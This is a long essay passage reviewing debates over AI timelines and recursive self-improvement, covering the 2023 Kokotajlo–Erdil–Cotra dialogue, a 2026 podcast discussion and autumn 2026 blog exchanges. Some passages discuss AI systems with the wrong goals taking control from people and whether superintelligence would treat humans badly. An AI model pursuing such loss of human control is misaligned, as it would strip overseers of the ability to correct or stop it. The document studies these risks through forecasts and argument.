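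Future shadow evaluations could test some of this if both camps recorded forecasts beforehand, as the CRUX collaborators did. The most informative evaluations would vary task length and openness separately, by including short questions that require judgment and months-long tasks that a computer can score. If agents mastered the long tasks but kept failing the short questions, Kapoor and Narayanan would have good evidence that judgment is the bottleneck. If agents began to earn acceptances around 2028, as METR's trend roughly implies, it would be much harder to argue that open-ended research will still need people.

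## Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in 2023 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, recorded their forecasts in a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in late 2023. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch. The two talked again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. By then Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and co-written *AI 2027*, and Erdil, the skeptic, had become a researcher at Google DeepMind.

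### The dialogue of 2023

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, invited Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra to write to one another for three hours while he asked questions. The resulting dialogue, *AI Timelines*, starts with their forecasts of when AI could replace 99 percent of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. They had also forecast when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy, but they soon put that question aside.

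Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on a model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train such an AI and when developers will have that much. The model treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would think a model of this kind had captured most of what mattered. He expected to agree with Cotra if it had, but if not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

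Erdil's median depends heavily on how likely he thinks the model is to be right. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone by 2063 is 80 percent if the model is right and 20 percent if it is wrong. At even odds, the overall chance by 2063 is 50 percent, which makes that year the median, as in Erdil's forecast. If he became 90 percent confident in the model, his median would fall to around 2040, because the model by itself gives about a 50 percent chance by 2036. His forecast for each case would stay the same. The 80 and 20 percent are invented, but the even odds and the agreement with Cotra were Erdil's.

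Cotra thought Erdil should already have been well above even odds, because AI had become more interesting as computing power grew, as people who forecast by computing power had expected. Erdil replied that he would expect this even if more computing power could never produce AGI. He also trusted his own reasoning less than the others seemed to trust theirs. He had once considered the computing power that evolution used to produce the human brain a solid upper limit on what AI would need. Later he noticed that such an estimate can only be made on a planet where evolution succeeded, so the real requirement could be higher. The correction turned out not to matter, but because he had missed it at first, he assumed he was missing other things.

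They also argued about Hofstadter's law, a joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for the law. Erdil would allow for it by multiplying the expected wait for AGI, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo said the law applies to forecasts that imagine a series of steps, and that nobody would halve the slope of a steady trend because of it. The distinction is fair, but he conceded that the early scenarios were the ones that depended on imagined steps. He could easily picture AGI in 2025 and had doubled the wait to get 2027.

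The exchange already outlined the argument about an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo thought research at OpenAI could go about ten times as fast if it had AI engineers that thought at ten times human speed. Habryka asked how they would help if progress came mainly from more computing power. Kokotajlo answered that about half of it came from better algorithms, that many improvements were still easy to find, and that software progress could accelerate sharply without a faster supply of chips. Cotra thought a tenfold speedup was a lot and expected companies to need time to learn to use such systems. Her caution looks justified so far. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 implied that AI assistance had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, though Anthropic's models were not yet the complete engineers Kokotajlo had described.

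In the future Erdil considered most typical, training runs would grow for another 5 to 10 years and then hit supply limits. AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after five years, and an AI company might earn $30 billion a year after ten. AI would be valuable, like the existing technology industry, but would not transform the economy. He expected it not to replace AI engineers because it might lose track of long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. Only the last of these weaknesses still looked like a serious obstacle in the 2026 tests of open-ended research.

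### What they said would change their minds

Transfer learning was the crux Erdil and Cotra shared. Kokotajlo described an AI that is trained on platform games, visual novels and point-and-click adventures, then becomes decent at its first shooting game after the equivalent of an hour's play. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially toward Kokotajlo's view, and it would have moved Cotra too. Transfer learning was not a crux for Kokotajlo, who thought AI could speed up research without learning new things as flexibly as people do.

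Cotra agreed with Kokotajlo about that, and compared such a system to a grizzly bear. A bear inherits excellent instincts for catching salmon, and an AI could have equally good instincts for programming without being able to learn an unrelated skill quickly. But she expected this inflexibility to cause many small problems, which was one reason her date was later than his.

Near the end, Kokotajlo improvised a scenario and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem at each stage if events followed it. The scenario ran about a year faster than he expected.

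| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a successor plays some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and it reportedly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
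| Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's confidence rises in fairly even steps, while Erdil's jumps from 30 to 95 percent at the last step. He explained that he had trouble imagining an AI that could do nearly all the work of running an AI company but was not AGI. He said he would be less sure if it could do only the research, and might hardly change his forecast. Participants in the Georgetown workshop later disagreed on the same question, whether skill at AI research carries over to other work.

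All three approved Habryka's closing summary of their positions. That is a better check on mutual understanding than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later came up with another test of their views over dinner, and Kokotajlo described it in a comment under the dialogue. He is a philosopher by training and does not write code, but he had many ideas for machine learning experiments. He thought that within 4 years, AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of them while he did the design and interpreted the results. Erdil thought this probably would not happen within 15 years. Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view if it happened within 4 years, and Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it did not.

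Kokotajlo appears to have been right. The agents in the August 2026 shadow evaluations were good at the engineering, and under the terms of this test Kokotajlo would have supplied the judgment they lacked.

### Looking back at the dialogue

In early 2025, people returned to the dialogue to judge how well it had held up. One commenter pointed out that AI was moving much faster than in Erdil's typical future. The commenter extrapolated OpenAI's revenue growth and projected about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue instead of ten. An Olympiad gold medal also looked likely in 2025, and AI reached that level in July.

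Erdil shortened his median forecast for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30, mainly because of AI revenue. He wrote that progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times as fast as he expected. But AI's ability to act on plans and stay coherent over long tasks had stayed roughly on the trend he expected, so he did not shorten his forecast by as much.

Cotra had moved further. She had helped fund tests of AI agents that she expected models to master in two or three years, but the models seemed likely to take only one to one and a half. She was also surprised, however, that she still had no assistant that could book her flights. She wrote that her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's if she had seen both fast benchmark progress and a useful assistant. Kokotajlo had never expected good assistants until a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned little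 from their absence. His median for AGI was still 2027.

He also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write machine learning papers by itself, but that the papers would often contain errors and would almost always be unimportant. He expected AI to do research reliably perhaps two years after that. The papers from the shadow evaluations were much like the ones he described, which supports the first half of his prediction. The second half remains open until the end of 2027.

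In 2026 Kokotajlo revisited his improvised scenario and judged that the world had roughly reached, some months late, the stage at which millions treat AI as a coworker. The main thing missing was a model that kept learning from its users. Based on the figures he gave in 2023, Erdil should then have put the chance of AGI within a few years at about 30 percent, but he thought it was lower. He could no longer remember how he had pictured the stage in 2023, and guessed that he had imagined something more impressive.

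Erdil had warned during the dialogue that the stages were too vague to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had also predicted their own reactions poorly. A conditional forecast is therefore a weaker commitment than it looks, unless the forecasters describe the event precisely enough to recognize it later.

### The discussion of November 2026

Patel expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate, but he told his audience in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that they agreed on much more than he had anticipated. He was not a neutral host, having explained two weeks earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) why he now expected superintelligence by 2030 and possibly within a year. He had worked on parts of that essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. His previous guest was Paul Christiano, who leads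 the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In that interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Erdil said his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano was over how likely a software-only singularity is. In the version he had in mind, the stock of chips and the amount of real-world data stay roughly fixed, but the feedback loop still continues through many tenfold improvements before it fizzles out, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. He thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence in this and put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years. Patel's summary gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which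 is the top of that range for a somewhat shorter period.

Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. He argued that AI companies seemed close to fully automating AI research, which he considered slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. Progress would then probably accelerate, and more likely than not by a lot. The faster research would soon remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for far more data than a person, and produce systems that could learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

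Kokotajlo's total requires high confidence at each step. If full automation by the end of 2028 were 75 percent likely, and a large acceleration after it were also 75 percent likely, the chance of both would be about 56 percent, and any doubt about the third step would lower that. Someone who accepted the same 75 percent for automation but gave a large acceleration only a 20 percent chance would get 15 percent, in the middle of Erdil's range. These figures are illustrative, but they show how Erdil could agree with much of what Kokotajlo says about automating research and still doubt the explosion.

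Patel had introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but did expect people to have lost control by then to AI systems with the wrong goals, unless the companies slowed down substantially.

### What they agreed on, and how AI would treat people

Both men thought the difference between 20 percent and more than 50 percent was not huge. They agreed that either figure was high enough that society needed to face how much the world might change and make a sensible plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a safe path to superintelligence was likely to need a global treaty.

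They disagreed about what such a plan should do now. Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to slow down substantially, but Erdil thought it was too early for a pause. The episode's subtitle quotes a reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." So their agreement was as limited as the one at the Georgetown workshop.

Patel said another important crux was how well AI systems would treat people once they far exceeded humanity in numbers and mental ability. Part of that question was how much to infer from the fact that current systems mostly seem nice. The two discussed whether superintelligence would be more like humanity's descendants or like invaders.

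This crux could matter more for policy than the difference in their forecasts. The chance that an explosion ends badly is the chance of an explosion multiplied by the chance that the resulting systems treat people badly. Suppose one person puts these chances at 20 and 10 percent, and another puts them at 55 and 70 percent. Their estimates of the overall danger would be 2 and 38.5 percent, a nineteenfold difference. Even if they agreed on the chance of an explosion, their estimates would still differ sevenfold. Neither man gave these numbers, but similar ones would explain how two people could consider their forecasts close and still disagree about a pause.

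Companies can train fairly capable AI systems to behave well most of the time, which is relevant evidence about how later systems will behave. But people can still inspect, correct and switch off current systems, so their good behavior is weaker evidence of how their successors would behave if nobody could overrule them.

### How far the forecasts moved

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Erdil's median |
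|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 2027, for 99% of remote jobs | 2063, for 99% of remote jobs |
| Early 2025 | 2027, for AGI | About 2055, for all remote jobs |
| Spring 2025 | 2028, for strong AGI | Between about 2045 and 2055, for all remote jobs |
| November 2025 | 2030, for strong AGI | |
| November 2026 | 2027, for full automation of AI research | 2040, for full automation |

The gap between their forecast dates shrank from 36 years to 13. Erdil accounts for all of the change. Kokotajlo's dates moved later as the AI Futures Project corrected its model, then returned to where they had started.

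The ratio between their expected waits, however, did not shrink. In 2023 Erdil expected to wait 40 years and Kokotajlo 4. In 2026 Erdil expected to wait about 13 years and Kokotajlo about one. The gap in calendar years matters more to someone planning a career or a law, while the ratio better shows how differently the two read the evidence.

The milestones also differ, so neither comparison is exact. If "full automation" includes physical work, it is harder to reach than automating remote jobs, and Erdil's forecast has moved by more than the 23 years in the table. Kokotajlo's milestone in the last row covers only AI research, which he has long expected AI to master before most other work. But Patel reports that Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027, a more demanding milestone than the one he used in 2023.

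Their near-term probabilities are somewhat fairer to compare, because both pairs look ahead about three years. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50 percent chance and Erdil gave it 6 percent. In 2026, Kokotajlo gave a software-only singularity a more than 50 percent chance and Erdil gave it 10 to 20 percent. Converted to odds, Kokotajlo's estimate was about 16 times Erdil's in 2023 and at least 4 to 9 times in 2026. By this measure they did move closer, again because Erdil changed his estimate.

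Events will test the older forecasts more sharply than the newer ones. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 about eight times the probability that Erdil did, and Erdil gave the opposite outcome about twice the probability that Kokotajlo did. In the newer forecasts, Kokotajlo gives an explosion before 2029 a 55 percent chance and Erdil gives it 20 percent, so the corresponding ratios are 2.75 and 1.8. When two forecasters' probabilities are this close, one outcome is weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

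### Whether argument or events moved Erdil

Erdil's own explanations mostly cite events, starting with the growth in AI companies' revenue. In 2026 he wrote that the world was developing faster than in 75 to 80 percent of the futures he had considered possible in late 2023. He added that his predictions had been consistently too pessimistic about the pace of progress because he had hedged against the chance that scaling would hit a bottleneck.

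Cotra had criticized that hedge in the dialogue, arguing that he should give the computing-power model more than even odds. He rejected her argument in 2023, then came to a similar conclusion after watching three more years of progress. Her argument may still have helped, since she had identified the assumption that he would later have to revise.

No one can know what Erdil would have believed if he had never talked to Kokotajlo. The two had many chances to influence each other, including the dialogue and the dinner. According to a sponsor's notice in Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, they were also scheduled to appear together in October 2026 on a panel organized by Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted a 2011 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion. But members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also came to expect more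 from AI between 2025 and 2026 without any organized debate, so events alone could have moved Erdil in the same direction.

Erdil's reason for doubting an intelligence explosion changed less than his timelines. In 2023 he distrusted arguments with wild conclusions and feared that he was overlooking something. In 2026 he still thought the evidence could not support high confidence in such an extreme claim. By then, he and Matthew Barnett had also argued that automation across the whole economy would matter more than automated research. Because of the news, he now expects AI to do everything sooner, but he still considers a sudden explosion in software unlikely.

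### Forecasts for 2027

Patel closed the discussion by asking for predictions about the following year. Together with Kokotajlo's opening remarks, they provide four tests.

| Who | Forecast for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI companies fully automate AI research (slightly more likely than not) | The companies still need people to choose or interpret experiments |
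| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | The best human experts still outperform AI at important mental work |
| Erdil | AI can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games | People can finish some game that AI cannot |
| Erdil | AI can control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed | The robots are still much slower than people |

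Erdil's forecast about games is bold, given how badly leading models had done at the board game Earthborne Rangers a few months earlier. It is also close to the demonstration that he said in 2023 would move him substantially toward Kokotajlo's view, because a store with tens of thousands of games must include many unlike anything in a model's training. He expects AI to beat every game in the store within a year or so, yet he still puts full automation in 2040.

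He could be consistent about this. A forecaster who expects evidence should account for it before it arrives, and his median has already moved by more than twenty years. The original test was also to pick up a game in an hour, which is harder than beating it after long practice. The result will be much more informative if someone records how much practice the AI needed on each game and whether it had access to a guide.

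Success on Erdil's two tests would not favor him over Kokotajlo, because a superintelligent AI should also be able to play any game and fold laundry. Failure would count more against Kokotajlo. If AI still cannot finish an ordinary video game at the end of 2027, it is not superintelligent, whereas Erdil's forecast would only have been somewhat too optimistic for one year.

The automation of AI research is a better test of their main disagreement, but mostly if it happens. Suppose a company automates its research in 2027. If progress then speeds up enormously, Erdil will have been wrong about the software-only singularity. If it speeds up only two- or threefold because experiments still have to wait for chips, Kokotajlo will have been right about the date, and Erdil will have been right to doubt an explosion.

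## Blog exchanges on recursive self-improvement

Patel had changed his mind about superintelligence shortly before he hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil. He explained why in an essay, one of several blog posts in which writers argued about recursive self-improvement in autumn 2026. The argument began as a long private debate between Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, and Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who foresaw the boom in cheap solar power and batteries. Smith had expected Naam to be less skeptical about AI, and persuaded him to write up his side as a guest post.

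### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expected AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but doubted that progress would run away even if AI did all the research. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In the simplest version of such a loop, an improvement worth 100 points makes research better, which leads to another improvement, and each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is a fifth, the later rounds add 20 points, then 4, then 0.8, and the total approaches 125. If it is a tenth, the total approaches about 111. To sustain itself, the loop needs each gain to be as large as the one before, so that every round adds another 100 points.

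Naam called his estimate tentative, and it is low compared with others. If his threshold corresponds to an r of 1 in Epoch's model, his estimate would be an r between 0.1 and 0.2. Epoch estimated r at 0.83 for chess software and 0.25 for the whole US economy.

In his follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) cited evidence from OpenAI that token use per researcher there had risen 124-fold, while experiments per researcher had risen only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were steady, doubling token use would increase the number of experiments by about 7 percent. This is good evidence that AI use is a poor measure of research output, but weaker evidence about how much AI can contribute, because experiments need chips, and researchers short of chips can't run many more experiments however good their AI is. The count also doesn't show whether AI helped them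 choose better experiments.

Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Epoch's findings in April had already made this doubtful, and METR's assessment of Anthropic in November made it harder to defend. Naam replied that Anthropic had forced METR to redact the most compelling evidence, which he called irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress soon. He wanted AI companies to compete over how much they disclosed. The complaint is fair, but missing evidence doesn't show that progress was steady.

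His own evidence in that post was the large gap between benchmark extrapolations and the tasks AI completed inside OpenAI and Google. The 133-fold and 177-fold gaps compared the companies' figures with an extrapolation for the best models available in September. When Naam used extrapolations for the same models the companies had reported on, the gaps shrank by about three quarters, to 33-fold and 41-fold. These gaps are still large, and he found that OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

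His case is easier to defend if it accepts the acceleration. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more research spending. They concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

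### Whether a million agents would help

Naam's follow-up, which Smith published on October 19, was about agent swarms, large groups of AI agents that work in parallel. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume that a company could run enormous numbers of artificial researchers. Naam compared those assumptions with experiments on groups of agents and found that more agents solved a set of problems faster, but adding agents soon did little to help them solve harder problems.

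Phil Trammell had raised a similar worry about dividing up research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste.

The most obvious counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which many people credited to a large swarm of agents, as Smith noted in his introduction to the post. The result shows that a swarm can solve an extremely hard problem, but not how well a few agents with the same model would have done. Naam's evidence is limited too, because he extended his curves to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment, and he acknowledged that he had less data than he would like. He ended with predictions about newly released Anthropic data and described what would change his mind.

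### How Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November 13 he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He wrote that his views had changed over three months, while he debated the question on and off his podcast and watched AI advance in fields where its answers are easy to check.

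In September, Patel recorded a conversation with the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, which he released as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Six days later he released an interview in which he asked Noam Brown what recent progress in mathematics implied for automated AI research.

Mathematics became the center of his argument. In 2023, he recalled, a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The progress also answered an objection he had once raised with Dario Amodei, that models knew so much about so many fields but never combined that knowledge into discoveries. In mathematics they had begun to do so, with hundreds of important results.

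Patel also cited the companies' figures. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of AI users among researchers used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures show how quickly researchers were adopting AI, but they don't measure research progress. Narayanan disagreed that Anthropic's chart was a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, because a company can delegate more tasks to AI without automating the whole process or making faster progress.

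For a year and a half, Patel had argued that models are much less useful than they seem because they lack basic human learning abilities, and he still thought so in late November. But he no longer expected this weakness to stop AI from automating AI research. He now thought that AI could become an excellent researcher first and that its research would then produce systems able to learn as people do. Kokotajlo and Cotra had told Erdil in 2023 that AI could speed up research without such flexible learning, and Patel had come to accept that part of their argument.

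Neither Patel's account nor the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study can separate the effect of the debates from that of the news. The people around Patel may also have influenced him. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thought that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplified any concern about AI. This might help explain why several people in that circle changed their minds at the same time, but it doesn't affect whether Patel's argument about mathematics is sound.

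### How fast without a singularity

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that automated research would produce as much progress in a single year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6, making progress about six times as fast. His forecast and Naam's are partly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Researchers at METR (2026) had warned in July that people defined recursive self-improvement in very different ways and that this had caused a lot of confusion.

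A self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself could still produce a burst of progress. If full automation made research six times as fast for a year before new ideas became too hard to find, Patel's forecast could come true without runaway self-improvement. Naam would still have reason to doubt a burst that large, because his data suggest that additional AI activity has added little to research.

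Progress can also speed up continually without ever becoming infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that this depends on the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. If every round takes six months, and efficiency doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on, efficiency will be about two million times its starting level after three years, but it will never become infinite. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of rounds will fit into one year. Ord found that this second kind of growth, a true singularity, requires a generation time that rapidly approaches zero, and that it is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

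This is a serious objection to a literal singularity, since training and testing a model takes time. It is a weaker objection to Patel's forecast, which requires only one year of very fast progress.

### Whether computers can check AI research

Patel's comparison with mathematics depends on a computer being able to check the results of AI research. Developers could then let AI practice research thousands of times and reward its successes, as they had done with programming. Patel argued that AI research is well suited to this because companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or produces a smarter model, and they can measure both.

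In another essay, Toby Ord had cautioned that he found little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open new fields in mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem without these abilities. He thought they would matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company can profit from a method that nobody understands.

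His historical example was the transformer, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful. A persistent system that combined known ideas might have found it sooner. Erdil, by contrast, had concluded from the same invention that only experiments could have shown how well it would work. Both could be right, since AI might be very good at proposing combinations but still have to wait for the chips needed to test them.

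The first important difference from mathematics is cost, because testing a training method means training a model. Patel paid for a study of whether data or model design had contributed more to recent progress, and it used tens of thousands of dollars of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. The answer was measurable, but no company could run millions of such tests on its largest models.

Cindy Wu, a critic on X, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't exploit, and that Patel had taken this work for granted. Patel answered with examples of measures that would work for any kind of AI.

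| Patel's proposed measure | What it would capture | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting text held back from training | How well the model has learned from its training text | Whether the model can plan and finish a long project |
| Time to master an unfamiliar video game | How quickly the model learns a new skill | Learning in settings without clear goals or quick feedback |
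| Time to work out general relativity from texts written before 1700 | Whether the model can make a deep discovery | Small improvements between one research idea and the next |
| Number of open mathematical problems solved | How well the model reasons when a proof exists | Whether the model can choose problems worth solving |

He added that real advances in learning methods tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. Developers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, then found them useful for other tasks.

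Patel's second reply is stronger, and it is a good answer to the claim that AI research has nothing to check. An AI system may learn to exploit any single measure, but a useless trick that raises scores on translation, images, games and proofs together is much harder to find. Companies could also keep some measures out of training and use them only as a final check.

His answer on which results deserve the next experiment is weaker. In 2017, researchers could not tell from the transformer's better translation score that it would become the basis of systems like ChatGPT. Narayanan argues more generally that a researcher's productivity is easy to see, while real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He calls the result the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make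 this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also had trouble choosing which datasets to try. They could already measure the results of every test, so better measures would not have helped them choose.

Computers can therefore check a valuable part of AI research, but checking is more expensive than in mathematics, and it takes longer to learn what a result is worth. Patel is right that this part could be enough for a large acceleration, because companies can gain a lot from making known methods cheaper and better. The case for AI that does all of the research is weaker.

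### Data and everyday work

Wu also thought Patel had dismissed the problem of getting data by assuming AI would produce it. The same worry had come up over the summer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The article describes the optimistic scenario, in which automated researchers generate practice material for their successors and then discover a more efficient way to learn.

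Patel answered with the study he had paid for, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and from artificially generated text. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in medicine or law, so Patel expected that AI systems doing research could do it too.

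The study is a useful answer for skills that people have already written about, but less useful for skills that leave few written traces. Because it uses public pre-training data, it also can't measure how much companies gain from the expert material they collect privately. OpenAI's work with Iowa farmers suggests that some of the data still has to come from outside. The study also found that changes in model design explained the smaller share of progress, which makes the transformer a less typical example.

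A reader named Jim said that he used AI every day at work and wasn't seeing anything like what the essay described. He asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI daily. Patel agreed with much of the criticism. He said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize Problem but could not edit his videos. He expected AI research to be an exception because so many of its results are measurable.

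Both men expected AI to struggle in ordinary offices at this stage, so Jim's experience is weak evidence against the forecast. But the forecast then depends heavily on that one exception. If AI research is more like video editing than like proving theorems, Patel has little other reason to expect superintelligence by 2030.

### Whether the explosion is the right question

Smith had stayed agnostic about Naam's argument when he published it, because he thought it was cogent but relied on many assumptions. He also doubted that it mattered much in practice whether Naam was right. In his introduction to Naam's first post, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would look godlike by 2040, whether or not an explosion came in 2027.

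By November 20, Smith had become more skeptical of how people in San Francisco discussed AI safety. They argued about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. If AI will become vastly more capable than people in any case, a policy that prevents only a sudden jump leaves many of the dangers in place. People could still misuse the systems or lose control of them later.

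That is a good reason not to treat a skeptical forecast as reassurance, but the speed still affects how much time people have to respond. A government can train inspectors, test safeguards and learn from accidents in 14 years, but may manage little more than an emergency order in 14 months.

Two days after Smith's essay, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tried to define responsible skepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The view he doubted is that AI will soon automate most AI research and accelerate progress, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will transform the world very soon after. In his view, a responsible skeptic starts from the fact that extraordinary changes are rare, but doesn't dismiss what AI can already do or assume that machines can't in principle match human abilities.

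Williams thought the best skeptical arguments concerned speed and scale, suggesting that self-improvement would be slower, superintelligence more uneven and social change more gradual. He knew of no argument that ruled out the faster scenario, so he wanted collective decisions to give it serious weight. He listed Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible skeptics.

Williams's standard rules out claims that AI progress is fake or certain to stop, but people can be right about the direction of progress and still give bad advice. Someone who predicts the automation of all work in 2028 and someone who predicts it in 2080 agree about the direction, but a student choosing a career needs to know which date is more accurate. Williams makes a stronger point when he says that a skeptic should prepare for being wrong. Naam meets that part of the standard, since he noted that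 forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

### Letters in place of a debate

Frustrated by Pinker's social media posts, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, and podcasters and debating societies quickly offered to host. Pinker declined because he thought live debates were confrontational and bad for finding the truth. Instead, he published an open letter with four arguments against fears of superintelligence and invited a written response.

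In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates were bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing was dishonorable. He promised to answer the arguments first and attack Pinker's honor afterward.

Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. He wrote that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect a limit just below human ability. This is a strong answer to the claim about intelligence, but the need for experiments is a separate obstacle, because a more intelligent system may still have to wait for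 their results.

One advantage of the written format was that Alexander could reproduce Pinker's statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and compare them with what later models did, which is hard to do fairly in a live debate. The format also let each man decide what the argument was about. Pinker picked the four arguments, and Alexander added the complaints about his conduct.

Naam was likewise free to choose the measures by which he judged the feedback loop, and Patel to choose which objections to answer. Patel's general manager, Max Farrens, read the objections out and partly acted as a moderator, telling Patel at one point that he still didn't understand the answer about data. In the 2023 dialogue, by contrast, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all gave probabilities for the same events, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked both of its groups the same questions. When Patel hosted Kokotajlo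 and Erdil, he asked both for predictions about 2027.

The blog posts provide the basis for a shared test. Naam's figures imply that AI inside OpenAI could succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. If automating research requires the same reliability on tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours, the task length has to grow 800-fold, which is between nine and ten doublings. It would have to double about every two and a half months to get there within two years, as Patel's forecast would roughly require. OpenAI could publish the task length regularly, and Naam and Patel could say in advance what doubling time would change each of their minds.
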